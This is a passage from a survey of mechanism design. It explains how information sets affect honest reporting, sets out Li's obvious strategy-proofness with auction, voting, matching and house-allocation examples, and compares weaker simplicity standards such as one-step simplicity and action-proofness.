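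Wang and Zheng extend this idea to any number of bidders and prices with their *open-by-two* auction. The bidders move in a fixed order at each price and can see everything that happened at earlier prices. If at least two bidders have already stayed at the current price, the next bidder sees who has stayed and who has left. Otherwise, she learns only that at most one has stayed. Suppose four bidders remain at price 5, and the first leaves while the second and third stay. The third decides knowing only that at most one bidder before her has stayed, but the fourth sees all three decisions.

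Honesty remains dominant because the auction is strongly reaction-proof. Suppose bidder B can react to bidder A's decision to stay or leave. If A made the decision at an earlier price, leaving meant losing, because the price has since gone up. If A made it at the current price, leaving also means losing, because the disclosure rule ensures that somebody else stays whatever A decides. Once A has lost, A is indifferent about the rest of the auction.

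The bidders in this auction cannot safely learn anything more. Suppose someone who now knows only that at most one bidder has stayed could tell whether everybody before him has left or one particular bidder has stayed. He could then copy that bidder. If all the others leave and the copied bidder's value is one step above the current price, the copied bidder gets a payoff of zero by staying and a chance to win at a profit by leaving, as in the two-bidder example.

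This boundary may be hard to maintain in an auction room, where people can see one another's hands. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that hiding bids can be costly and can make bidders suspect the auctioneer. When only two bidders remain, the second to move must not see the first's latest decision, so an auctioneer would probably need to collect their decisions privately at each price.

### Swaps with hidden requests

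Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the *top trading cycles* algorithm in 1974. In its simplest form, each agent owns one item and points to the owner of the item they like best among those that remain. This always forms at least one cycle, which may be a single agent pointing to herself. The agents in the cycle each take the item they want and leave, and the others point again.

Suppose Ann owns a and ranks the items b, c, a from best to worst. Ben owns b and ranks them c, b, a. Cat owns c and likes a best. Ann points to Ben, Ben to Cat and Cat to Ann, so all three get their favourites. If Cat preferred to keep c, she would point to herself and leave. Ben would then keep b, and Ann would be left with a.

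The rule is strategy-proof. When an agent leaves, she gets her favourite among the remaining items. She could not have joined an earlier cycle by lying, because no one in those cycles was pointing to her.

Letting agents see where others point would undermine this. If Cat could see Ann's choice, she might plan to keep c if Ann points to Ben and to point to Ann otherwise. Ann would then end up with a if she honestly pointed to Ben. If she pointed to Cat instead, she would get c, which she prefers to a.

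Chew and Wang designed a staged version in which nobody can make such a plan. Wang and Zheng extend it to rules under which an agent may own several items and, when an owner leaves, any remaining items pass to others. Each round has up to three parts:

1. *Renunciation.* Owners without a trading partner say in turn whether their favourite remaining item is one of their own. If an owner says yes, she goes straight to the third part.
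2. *Designation.* If they have all said no, they each name the owner who has their favourite item. That person becomes their trading partner until he or she leaves.
3. *Assertion.* Once a cycle forms, its members each choose an item from their partner's holdings and leave. An owner who kept her own holdings chooses from those.

The agents see only the options available to them, not whom the others have named. In the example, Ann, Ben and Cat all renounce their own items. When Cat decides whether to keep c, she cannot know that Ann wants b.

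Wang and Zheng prove that honesty is dominant by showing that an agent can affect what the others see only by leaving the market. Suppose Ann considers two reports and is still in the market after both. In each round the others see the same options in either case, so they follow their plans and make the same moves, and the same cycles form. Another agent can therefore distinguish the two cases only if Ann has left in at least one of them. Once she has left with an item, she doesn't care what the others do, so the mechanism is strongly reaction-proof.

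### Choosing from menus

The successful version of serial dictatorship is a menu mechanism, as Mackenzie and Zhou (2022) use the term in *Menu Mechanisms*. At each turn, an agent picks from a menu of things he or she might receive. They point out that economists already knew many of the algorithms behind such mechanisms and had studied their direct versions, but had not checked the incentives of people who play them in stages.

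They use *everywhere-dominance*, a stricter standard than ordinary dominance. It requires honesty to be the best policy even for an agent who has already made a mistake. This makes sense for menus, because an agent who picked the wrong item earlier can still pick his favourite from the next menu. In other gradual mechanisms, he may have no honest answer left. A bidder with a value of 4 who mistakenly stays at price 5 has reported a value above 5, and every later form allows only answers consistent with that report.

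Mackenzie and Zhou also introduced the term "reaction-proofness", but for a narrower condition, in which a reaction cannot harm an agent because the agent's assignment is already final. Wang and Zheng's strong version requires only that the agent be indifferent among the remaining outcomes, so it also covers elections and other decisions that affect everyone. In the staged version of top trading cycles, agents name the owner of their favourite item before they name the item, so it is not a menu mechanism.

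Menu mechanisms also give participants more privacy than direct ones, according to an earlier version of Mackenzie and Zhou's work, which defined how informative a mechanism is. In serial dictatorship with three items, for example, agent 1 reveals her favourite but not how she ranks the other two, and agent 3 reveals nothing.

### When an honest report misleads

A designer might let agents report in turn even though honesty is then no longer dominant. Honest reporting by everyone is still an equilibrium if the rule is strategy-proof, but there may be others. *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* (Schummer and Velez, 2021) describes equilibria in which some agents would do strictly worse by being honest. This can happen even if the rule is *non-bossy*, meaning that agents cannot change what others get without changing their own outcome, because an honest report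 may give a false impression of somebody else's preferences.

An invented example shows how. Ann, Ben and Cat vote in that order on a proposal, and each sees the earlier votes. The proposal passes if Ben votes for it or if Ann and Cat both do. In a secret ballot, an honest vote would be a dominant strategy. Everyone knows that Ben supports the proposal and that Ann and Cat always disagree, but Ben doesn't know which of them is in favour. The following strategies form an equilibrium:

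- Ann votes against her true preference.
- If Ann votes yes, Ben votes no. If she votes no, he votes yes.
- Cat votes honestly.

Ben's strategy makes sense given Ann's. If she votes yes, he infers that she really opposes the proposal and that Cat supports it. He expects their two votes to pass it, so he loses nothing by voting no. If Ann votes no, he infers that Cat will vote no too, and that the proposal needs his vote.

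Now suppose Ann supports the proposal. By voting no, she gets Ben to vote yes, and it passes. If she honestly voted yes, Ben would wrongly conclude that Cat was in favour, so he would vote no. Cat would then vote no too, and the proposal would fail. So Ann has a strict incentive to lie. If she opposes the proposal, it passes however she votes, so she has no reason to change her strategy.

Ben is willing to vote no only because he is certain how Cat will vote. If there were even a small chance that Ann and Cat both wanted the same thing, he would vote yes to be safe, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Schummer and Velez prove more generally that honesty is a best response for every agent in every equilibrium if the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, the order of reports is fixed, and the agents think that any combination of individually possible preferences might occur. For a random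 order, they add symmetry conditions on the agents' beliefs and on the rule. Under such conditions, every equilibrium leaves all agents as well off as they would be if everyone were honest.

More information about other agents can also remove bad equilibria. Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design*, considers agents who receive noisy signals of one another's types. Some rules are fully implementable only when agents have these signals, because the signals eliminate unwanted equilibria. If the designer needs only one good equilibrium, the signals do not make more rules achievable, because any rule that is incentive compatible with them is also incentive compatible without them.

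## Use information sets to make the dominant strategy obvious

A dominant strategy can be hard to recognize. To check that she should bid her true value in a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder has to compare her payoffs under each combination of bids the others might have made. In an ascending auction, she only has to compare the current price with her value. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, expressed this difference as a condition on the game tree. The previous section treated what agents see mainly as a risk to other people's incentives, but seeing a move can also make an agent's own choice easier, because she doesn't have to consider what that move might have been.

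### The worst result of honesty against the best result of lying

Compare a strategy S with another strategy S′ for the same agent. An *earliest point of departure* is an information set that the agent could reach under either strategy and at which the two prescribe different actions. S is *obviously dominant* if, for every S′ and every earliest point of departure I,

max u(S′ from I) ≤ min u(S from I).

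The left side is the best payoff that S′ could yield from I onwards, and the right side is the worst payoff that S could yield. Both allow for every history in I, every chance move and anything the other agents might do later. A game form is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy for each of their possible preferences.

Ordinary dominance is less demanding because it compares S and S′ against the same plans by the others. Obvious dominance compares the agent's worst possible outcome from following S with her best possible outcome from deviating to S′, even if the others' plans differ between the two cases.

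Suppose a bidder values a book at $3.50 in a second-price auction with whole-dollar bids, and nobody wins if the highest bid is tied. Her dominant strategy is to bid 4, which wins whenever the highest rival bid is 3 or less. Bidding 7 instead makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is 4, 5 or 6, and then she pays more than the book is worth to her. But to see this, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. If she looks only at the possible outcomes of each bid, she sees that she could gain $3.50 by bidding 7 and getting the book for free, and that she could bid 4 and not get the book.

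The seller could instead use an ascending auction for the book, starting at zero. As before, no one wins if all the remaining bidders leave together. Bidding 4 corresponds to staying in up to a price of 3 and leaving at 4.

| Decision | Worst result of the recommended action | Best result of deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 4 rather than 7 | 0 | 3.50 |
| Clock at 2: stay rather than leave | 0 | 0 |
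| Clock at 4: leave rather than stay | 0 | 0 |

If she stays at 2 and follows her strategy afterwards, she either wins at 2 or 3 and makes a profit, or leaves at 4 with nothing. Leaving at 2 gives her nothing for certain. At 4, the best she can do by staying is leave later with nothing.

Staying is no longer obviously dominant if ties are settled at random, as in Wang and Zheng's version. A bidder who left at 2 might then get the book for 2, a profit of 1.50, while staying might bring her nothing. Their auction had to hide some moves for the same reason. Li avoids such ties by asking the bidders in turn.

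Serial dictatorship, in which agents choose items in a fixed order, shows the effect of information sets in a setting without money. Suppose agent 2 ranks the items a, b, c and has to submit his ranking before he knows what agent 1 took. An honest report might get him b, because agent 1 may have taken a. A false report of b, a, c might get him a, because agent 1 may have taken b. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant, although it is dominant. If he can see which two items are left, his single information set splits into three, and in each of them he can take the better item.

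Obvious strategy-proofness is a property of a particular game form, whereas strategy-proofness belongs to the social choice function. Two game trees can therefore implement the same function even though only one of them is obviously strategy-proof.

An obviously strategy-proof game form is also strategy-proof, and no group can make all its members strictly better off by deviating together. To prove the second claim, Li supposes such a group exists and considers the first member to depart from honesty. For this member, some result of departing is strictly better than some result of honesty, so honesty was not obviously dominant.

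### An agent who cannot reason case by case

Li gives the condition a foundation by describing an agent with a limited understanding of the game. The agent knows what might follow each of his plans, but cannot work out what another plan would have led to in the same circumstances. Suppose he ranks four outcomes a, b, c, d, and another agent makes a hidden move, up or down:

| | Game 1, up | Game 1, down | Game 2, up | Game 2, down |
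|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | a | c | a | c |
| **Right** | b | d | d | b |

Left is dominant in the first game, since the agent prefers a to b and c to d. In the second, Right is better if the other agent plays down. But in both games, Left leads to a or c and Right leads to b or d. An agent who knows only the possible outcomes of each action can't tell the games apart, so he can't recognise that Left is dominant in the first.

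Two games are indistinguishable to an agent if his information sets and actions in one correspond to those in the other, so that he can have the same experiences in both and the same outcomes can follow each experience. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if the corresponding strategy is dominant in every game the agent cannot distinguish from the one he is playing.

To see why, suppose the best result of some deviation beats the worst result of the strategy. Then there is an indistinguishable game in which the other players' behaviour produces that worst result if the player follows the strategy and that best result if he deviates, so the strategy is not dominant in that game. Conversely, suppose a deviation gives the player a better result than the strategy in some indistinguishable game. Both results are also possible after the corresponding point of departure in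 the original game, so the strategy is not obviously dominant there.

A bidder of this kind might confuse a second-price auction with a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, he either wins and pays no more than his bid, or loses and pays nothing. But in a third-price auction, bidding above his value can be a best response, so he cannot be sure that bidding his value is optimal. An obviously dominant strategy remains a best response even if he confuses the rules in this way.

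The US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 spectrum auction shows why this can matter in practice. It included a reverse auction that paid television stations to give up their broadcast rights. To determine which stations could share the remaining channels, the Commission had to solve a graph-colouring problem with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million edges. As Li (2024) points out in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, most bidders lacked the computing power to check this work. But each station received a series of falling offers and could always quit and keep its rights. As long as the offer exceeded the value of staying on air, continuing could not leave the station worse off than quitting, whatever the algorithm did.

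### Why every move can be public

The designer cannot always start from the direct mechanism, as they can when honesty only has to be dominant, because collecting all the reports at once may be what prevents honesty from being obviously dominant. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, identify finding a suitable game tree for each rule as the main difficulty.

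Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, use a *gradual revelation principle* to narrow the search for obviously strategy-proof game forms. If any such form implements a rule, then so does one with perfect information in which the agents take turns narrowing down their preferences.

The designer can give agents perfect information without losing obvious dominance. Suppose the designer splits an information set into single histories. Before the split, the agent compared the worst result of honesty across all histories in the set with the best result of lying across all of them. After the split, she only compares results that follow the same history. The old comparison already covered these results, so honesty remains obviously dominant. The other agents can now react to more of what has happened, but the old comparison also included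 every course of play their reactions could produce.

Bade and Gonczarowski convert any suitable game form in several steps:

1. Make every move public, so that each information set contains one history.
2. Label each action with the set of preferences that would lead the agent to take it, as in a gradual mechanism.
3. If an agent's answer already settles what she will get, let her reveal the rest of her preferences at once.
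4. Delete the branches that honest agents never reach.
5. Merge consecutive moves by the same agent, and delete moves that leave no choice.

*A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2020) gives a more general version that doesn't require agents to remember their earlier moves and also covers rules that use chance. The administrator randomly picks a game form at the start, and the agents then take turns making public announcements. Mackenzie calls this a *round table*.

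The designer therefore only has to decide who answers after each history and how detailed that answer should be, not what each agent should see. The designer can often show that nobody could answer first. Bade and Gonczarowski use a test that helps with this. If two different answers could each lead to an agent's favourite among the outcomes still possible, one of her answers must guarantee that outcome. Otherwise an honest answer might fail to get it for her while some other answer might succeed.

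Impossibility proofs can also ignore most of the possible preferences. A tree that works for all of them still works for a smaller set after pruning, Li's term for deleting the branches that the smaller set never uses. So to show that no tree works, it is enough to find a few preferences for which nobody can go first.

### What is possible

Results differ sharply by setting:

| Setting | Rule | Is there an obviously strategy-proof tree? |
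|---|---|---|
| One good for sale | Highest bidder wins at the second-highest bid | Yes |
| Several goods for sale | Any efficient rule that charges losers nothing | No |
| Two alternatives | Majority rule with three or more voters | No |
| Two alternatives | Change only if everyone agrees | Yes |
| Three or more alternatives, any strict rankings | Any efficient rule except dictatorship | No |
| Options on a line, single-peaked preferences | Median ideal point with three or more voters | No |
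| Options on a line, single-peaked preferences | Lowest ideal point, if there is a lower limit | Yes |
| Items without owners | Serial dictatorship | Yes |
| One item per owner, any strict rankings | Top trading cycles with three or more owners | No |
| One item per owner, single-peaked preferences | The crawler | Yes |
| Students and schools, arbitrary priorities | Any stable rule | No |
| Students and schools, acyclic priorities | Student-proposing deferred acceptance | Yes |
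| Units to share, single-peaked preferences | Sequential allotment | Yes |
| Plans made under uncertainty | Any unanimous rule except dictatorship | No |

### Voting and safeguards

With three or more alternatives and no restriction on rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already rules out every efficient strategy-proof rule except dictatorship. Under dictatorship, the dominant strategy is easy to make obvious, since the dictator just picks an outcome.

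Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof, but with three or more voters it fails Bade and Gonczarowski's test. The first voter's favourite could win even if she votes against it, provided the others all support it, but no vote of hers can guarantee that it wins. Voting aloud does not help, because somebody still has to vote first.

When a rule changes the status quo only with everyone's consent, a game tree in which each voter in turn may veto the change makes the dominant strategy obvious. If a supporter lets the vote continue, the worst that can happen is that somebody else vetoes the change, which is no worse for her than vetoing it herself.

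Bade and Gonczarowski show that every obviously strategy-proof tree for two alternatives that allows either to win has much the same structure, which they call a *proto-dictatorship*. For example, Ann might be able to impose "yes". If she passes, Ben can impose "no", and if he passes too, Cat decides. A player who likes the outcome on offer can have it at once, and one who dislikes it loses nothing by passing.

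Voters have *single-peaked preferences* if the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported ideal points is then strategy-proof. With three or more voters, this rule fails the same test, because the first voter to answer may not get her ideal point even if she reports it truthfully, but she will get it whatever she reports if all the other voters share it.

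A rule that chooses the lowest ideal point can give voters an obvious dominant strategy, provided that the options have a lower limit. The designer starts at that limit and moves up one option at a time, letting each voter in turn stop the process. Suppose a voter's ideal tax rate is 30 per cent and the rate has reached 25. If she plans to stop it at 30, the result will be between 25 and 30. Stopping now would give her 25, which is no better than any of those results.

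Bade and Gonczarowski find that the available rules combine this process with dictatorship. In a *dictatorship with safeguards against extremism*, one person can choose freely within a central range but needs the consent of more and more people to go further outside it. Suppose a mayor can set any tax rate from 20 to 30 per cent. If she wants a higher rate, the rate climbs from 30 until someone stops it. She and the treasurer can stop it at any point, and the auditor can stop it from 35 onwards. If the mayor wants 40, the treasurer 38 and the auditor 25, the auditor stops the rate at 35.

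When the options are whole numbers, these are the only rules that have an obviously strategy-proof tree and always choose the voters' ideal point when they all share one, except that a proto-dictatorship may sometimes settle the choice between two neighbouring options. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme independently described the same possibilities as a condition on median-type rules. The result seems reasonable for some decisions, such as those an organisation would delegate to one person within limits. But it excludes the median, which treats all voters alike and is probably the rule most committees would prefer.

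### Auctions

For problems in which each agent is either in or out, such as winning a contract or selling a licence, Li characterises all the suitable trees. Each is essentially a *personal-clock auction*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure result, such as leaving with nothing, and a tentative one whose price keeps getting worse for that agent. Agents can face different prices, and one agent's price may depend on what others have done. According to a later result by Li and Lo, the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof format for selling one good when the highest-value bidder must win and only the winner pays.

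Bade and Gonczarowski prove that with two or more goods, no efficient rule that charges losers nothing has a game tree that gives every bidder an obviously dominant strategy, even if each bidder values a bundle at the sum of the values of its parts. They consider a bottle of wine and a violin sold in successive ascending auctions. Suppose a bidder values the bottle at 4 and the violin at 10, and the bottle's price is 3. She might lose both auctions if she stays and might get the violin for free if she leaves, so staying is not obviously dominant, even though the violin bidders in the example know nothing about the wine auction.

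Bade and Gonczarowski doubt that a violin auction months later makes honest bidding for the wine any harder to understand. This is a good objection to treating Li's condition as a complete account of what people find obvious. The condition lets a bidder imagine the violin auction going differently depending on what she does in the wine auction, but an ordinary bidder would probably assume it goes the same way.

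Randomisation can give the designer more options. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) builds some mechanisms by drawing at random from a family of generalised ascending auctions, each of which is obviously strategy-proof by itself.

### Why three owners cannot trade in the open

Li's proof that top trading cycles, the rule for swapping owned items, has no obviously strategy-proof tree for three or more owners needs only two possible rankings for each of them:

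| Owner | Item | Possible rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | b, c, a or c, b, a |
| Ben | b | c, a, b or a, c, b |
| Cat | c | a, b, c or b, a, c |

Suppose a suitable tree exists. We delete the branches that these six rankings never use and look at the first point where somebody has a real choice. Nobody has revealed anything before then, so the other two owners could still have either of their rankings.

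Suppose Ann has this first choice and her true ranking is b, c, a. If she is honest, and Ben wants c while Cat wants b, those two trade and Ann keeps a, her least favourite. If she falsely puts c first, and Cat wants a, Ann and Cat trade and Ann gets c. She prefers c to a, so honesty is not obviously dominant for her.

The table looks the same from each owner's position, so the argument also applies to Ben and Cat. If Ben moves first and his true ranking is c, a, b, Ann and Cat may trade with each other and leave him with b, while a lie might get him a. If Cat moves first and her true ranking is a, b, c, Ann and Ben may trade and leave her with c, while a lie might get her b. So no owner can have the first real choice. No suitable tree exists, because a tree without real choices always leads to the same outcome, while the outcome of top trading cycles depends on the owners' rankings. The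 same is true with more owners, since the additional owners might all like their own items best.

The problem disappears with two owners. The designer asks Ann whether she wants to swap and, if she says yes, asks Ben. If Ann says yes, the worst that can happen is that she keeps her own item, which is also what she would get by saying no.

Peter Troyan generalised this to versions of the rule in which each item has a priority order over agents. He showed that a suitable tree exists only if the priorities never give more than two agents something to trade at once, a condition he later called *weak acyclicity*. Such a tree works for two traders because each can take an item he or she controls or wait for the other. If neither wants to take one, each must want something the other controls, and they can swap.

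Other efficient rules for allocating houses can involve more than two people at once. Bade and Gonczarowski give an example with four agents and four houses. Agent 1 may take a, b or c. If she declines, everyone knows that she likes d best, and she becomes a *lurker* for it. The designer can then rule out giving d to agent 2 without losing efficiency, so it is safe to bring in agent 3 while the first two are still waiting. If agent 3 takes d, agent 1 gets another chance to choose a, b or c. If agent 3 takes any other house, agent 1 gets d.

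This example corrected the claim, in the first version of *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, that efficient trees never need lurkers. The paper's main result still holds. Without monetary transfers, *random priority*, which draws an order at random and then lets agents choose in turn, is the only rule that is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric. Pycia and Troyan (2016) suggest that this explains the rule's popularity.

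Bade and Gonczarowski prove that trees with at most two ordinary traders and any number of lurkers can implement every efficient house allocation rule that is implementable in obviously dominant strategies. They admit that some of these trees are hard even to describe. An agent may need a different, complicated argument at each point to see that honesty is safe, so a game can satisfy Li's condition even though few people would call it simple.

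### Matching students to schools

A matching of students to schools is *stable* if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Student-proposing *deferred acceptance* always finds a stable matching. Students apply to their favourite schools. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. This is the only stable rule that is strategy-proof for students.

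Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that no stable rule has a suitable tree for general priorities. A small market with one place at each school shows why:

| School | Priority order | Student | Possible rankings of schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann, Ben, Cat | Ann | Y, X, Z or Z, Y, X |
| Y | Ben, Cat, Ann | Ben | Z, Y, X or X, Z, Y |
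| Z | Cat, Ann, Ben | Cat | X, Z, Y or Y, X, Z |

Again, suppose Ann has the first real choice, and her true ranking is Y, X, Z. If she is honest and Cat also wants Y most, Y keeps Cat, and Ann ends up at X. If she instead claims to prefer Z, and Ben and Cat both want X most, X keeps Ben, so Cat applies to Z and displaces Ann, who then gets into Y. So a lie might get her into her favourite school, while honesty might not. Ben and Cat face the same problem if either goes first.

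If all schools rank the students the same way, deferred acceptance reduces to serial dictatorship, and the students can choose in order of priority. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski extend this to *acyclic* priorities. Priorities contain a cycle if some school ranks three students a, b, c in that order while another ranks c above a. Without cycles, schools can still disagree about which of two students comes first, but those two can take turns without involving anyone else.

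Suppose two students, Ann and Ben, are applying to schools, some of which rank Ann first while the others rank Ben first. The designer asks Ann whether her favourite school ranks her first. If it does, she gets it, and Ben picks from what remains. If not, the designer asks Ben the same question. If he also says no, each wants a school that ranks the other first, so both can have their favourite. Ann gives up nothing by saying no, because she can still have any school that ranks her first.

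Acyclicity is a strong condition. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that in a large market where schools rank students at random, almost certainly no stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof for most of the students. In 2020, Clayton Thomas classified the priorities for which deferred acceptance can be implemented in an obviously strategy-proof way.

### Sharing units and moving along a line

Single-peaked preferences help more when people care only about their own share. Suppose two colleagues, Ann and Ben, have to cover four shifts, and each has an ideal number. They start with two shifts each. If Ann wants more and Ben wants fewer, one shift moves from Ben to Ann, and both then say whether to move another. The process stops as soon as either objects. An honest agent agrees only to changes that bring her closer to her ideal number, so the worst that can happen when she agrees is that the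 other refuses and she stays where she was.

This tree implements the *uniform rule* for two people. Massó, Arribillaga and Neme (2021) proved the result in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof* for a large family of rules that includes the uniform rule for any number of people. The rules in this family are efficient and strategy-proof, and if an agent gets more by changing her report, nobody else gets more.

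A similar idea works for exchanging owned items that lie on a line, such as parking spaces along a street. In Sophie Bade's *crawler*, agents say in turn, from left to right, whether their favourite remaining space is at or to the left of the one they hold. The first to say yes takes that favourite and leaves. If someone else held it, that person and everyone between it and the space given up move one remaining space to the right. The questions then start again from the left.

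Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat hold spaces 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Ben both rank them 3, 2, 1, and Cat ranks them 1, 2, 3. Ann and Ben say no, and Cat takes space 1. Ann moves to space 2 and Ben to space 3. Ben keeps space 3 because it is his favourite, so Ann is left with space 2. Under top trading cycles, Ann and Cat would have swapped and Ben would have kept space 2.

The crawler's questions are obviously safe to answer honestly. An agent who says yes gets her favourite remaining space. An agent who says no prefers a space further right, so any move to the right brings her closer to it, and she never ends up with a space she likes less than her current one. If she lied and took a space now, the best she could get would be her current one.

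*The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026) compares the two rules when agents report their preferences simultaneously. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy under both, but there may be other Nash equilibria. Under the crawler, every equilibrium leaves each agent at least as well off as keeping his or her original item, and no better off than if everyone reported honestly. For any two equilibrium allocations, giving each agent the better of his or her two items produces another equilibrium allocation.

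Top trading cycles lacks this structure even with three agents. Suppose Cat's ranking in the example were 2, 1, 3. Ben and Cat would swap if everyone reported honestly, but in another equilibrium Ann and Cat swap, which Ann prefers. Yet top trading cycles does have an obviously strategy-proof tree when there are at most three agents and preferences are single-peaked. Kurashita concludes that having such a tree does not guarantee this structure in the direct mechanism's equilibria.

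### Plans for an uncertain future

Sometimes a group must decide in advance what to do in each possible state of the world. Economists call such a plan a *social act*. Éric Bahel and Yves Sprumont found many strategy-proof rules for choosing one when agents maximise expected utility and may value outcomes differently and disagree about probabilities. Under the simplest of these rules, each agent controls what happens in certain states. One council member might choose how to spend a surplus after a mild winter, and another after a harsh one. Each does best to choose their favourite project.

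Panda and Pramanik (2026) show in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* that, with at least two states and three outcomes, a rule that respects unanimous preferences has an obviously strategy-proof game tree only if it is dictatorial.

Suppose Ann controls spending after a mild winter and Ben controls it after a harsh one. Ann thinks a mild winter has a probability of 0.6, and she has to choose before Ben. A park is worth 1 to her, a road 0.9 and a car park 0. If she chooses the park and Ben chooses the car park, her expected payoff is 0.6. If she chooses the road and Ben chooses the park, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. Choosing the park is therefore not obviously dominant, because its lowest expected payoff is below the road's highest. If Ben went first, he could face the same difficulty.

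As with the wine and the violin, part of what Ann cares about depends on someone else's later choice. Under Li's condition, she must compare the worst choice that could follow if she is honest with the best that could follow if she lies. Letting her see more cannot help, because Ben hasn't chosen yet.

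## Choose a standard of simplicity and compare it with how people behave

Li's criterion excludes some choices that look easy, such as bidding honestly for a bottle of wine when a violin auction will follow. It also admits some that are very hard. If White can always force a win at chess, for example, every winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win. Theorists have since proposed other standards, which differ mainly in how many of her own later moves an agent must plan and how she compares the cases she might be in. Experiments can test whether people find their dominant strategy more often in games that meet a given standard.

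### Planning one move ahead, or none

Under obvious dominance, an agent need not predict what others will do, but she must be able to plan all her own later moves. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) relaxes this assumption. At each information set, the agent plans only for the moves within her *planning horizon*. An action meets this standard if the worst result that can follow it, given this partial plan, is at least as good as the best result that can follow any other action. Anything may happen outside the horizon, including mistakes of her own. She can make a new plan at her next move.

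If a player's horizon covers all her later moves, the standard is Li's obvious strategy-proofness. If it covers only her next move, Pycia and Troyan call the game *one-step simple*. If she plans no later moves, they call it *strongly obviously strategy-proof*.

In an ascending auction with whole-dollar prices up to $7, a bidder who values a book at $3.50 can stay at $2 and plan to leave at the next price. At worst she gets nothing, the same as if she left now. She can reason the same way at $3, so the auction is one-step simple, even though she keeps abandoning her previous plan. The auction is not strongly obviously strategy-proof, because if she can't rely on her later moves, staying might end with her winning at $6 and losing $2.50. Leaving doesn't meet that standard either, because by staying she might get the book for $2.

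Offering her the book for $2 meets even this standard. Pycia and Troyan prove that every strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism is equivalent to one in which agents move at most once, each choosing from a menu. If the menu has three or more options, the agent gets what she picks. If it has two, the result may also depend on others, but picking the one she prefers is still safe. They suggest this helps explain why posted prices are so common. However, when bidders may have three or more different values, such a mechanism cannot always sell the good to whoever values it most.

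One-step simplicity is less restrictive. When a single good is for sale, any rule with an obviously strategy-proof game also has a one-step simple one. Without money, the standard excludes some games. Pycia and Troyan show that obviously strategy-proof games without transfers are equivalent to *millipede games*, in which an agent can take one of the items on offer and leave, or sometimes pass. In one example, two agents choose among 100 objects. An agent who likes object 100 best and object 1 second best can take object 1 immediately. Passing is obviously dominant, but she may then wait dozens of moves before she can take either object. One-step simplicity excludes this game because it requires that, if she passes, her next move let her take either everything she could have taken before or everything that was possible but not yet on offer.

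### Between case-by-case reasoning and the worst case

Ordinary dominance requires an agent to compare strategies case by case, while obvious dominance lets her compare only the worst outcome of one strategy with the best outcome of another. Arribillaga and colleagues combine the two by dividing agents into groups. Each agent reasons case by case about the plans of her own group, whose members may have talked beforehand, and considers only the worst and best cases for everyone else's behavior. The resulting condition is ordinary strategy-proofness when all agents form one group and obvious strategy-proofness when each agent is alone. A rule that meets the condition under one division into groups also meets it under any coarser division.

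This makes it possible to implement majority voting by Ann, Ben and Cat, which no obviously strategy-proof game can do. Suppose Ann and Ben belong to one group and vote at the same time, and Cat votes after seeing both votes. If Ann supports the proposal and takes it as given that Ben will vote yes, her own yes guarantees that it passes. If she takes it as given that he will vote no, voting no herself would guarantee that it fails. In both cases an honest vote is safe, whatever she assumes about Cat. The same is true for Ben, and Cat decides any tie.

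Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin similarly group the possible cases instead of the agents. Chew and Wang weaken Li's condition using the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event occurs should also make it when they don't know if the event occurs.

Li compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying, which also explains why he needs staged games. Such games add nothing under ordinary dominance, and *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games* (Xiong 2024) proves that they also add nothing under a standard that compares the worst result of honesty with the worst result of lying. Under either of these two standards, if honesty passes in each of two situations, it also passes when the agent cannot tell them apart. Under Li's standard it may then fail, because the worst result of honesty may come from one situation and the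 best result of lying from the other.

Linchen Zhang's *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* introduces *action-proofness*, a standard for an agent who compares actions case by case but cannot rely on her own later moves. At every information set that the recommended strategy reaches, the recommended action must be at least as good as any other action in every case, even if she plays badly after the recommended action and would have played well after the other.

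The sealed-bid second-price auction for the book is action-proof, since a bidder who moves only once has no later moves to get wrong, but it is not obviously strategy-proof. The ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof but not action-proof, because staying at 2 is worse than leaving if the bidder then stays until 6 and wins.

| How she compares cases | She can rely on all her later moves | Only on her next move | On none |
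|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | Strategy-proof | | Action-proof |
| Case by case within her group, extremes outside it | Obviously strategy-proof for that division into groups | | |
| Worst against best | Obviously strategy-proof | One-step simple | Strongly obviously strategy-proof |

Each standard implies those above it in its column and those to its left in its row, but none of these implications holds in reverse. Neither obvious strategy-proofness nor action-proofness implies the other. Zhang constructs a game that satisfies both but is not strongly obviously strategy-proof.

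*Local Dominance* (Catonini and Xue, 2020) proposes a standard that does not fit into this table. The player has a blurred view of the future and compares two actions mainly by what may happen at the current stage. According to Zhang, the definition in Catonini and Xue's 2026 version requires that, if the recommended action ends the player's part in the game, its worst result be at least as good as the other action's best. In all other cases, "continuing in the same way" after both actions must lead to the same outcome. For example, in an auction where bidders take turns, a player can compare leaving now with bidding and leaving at her next turn.

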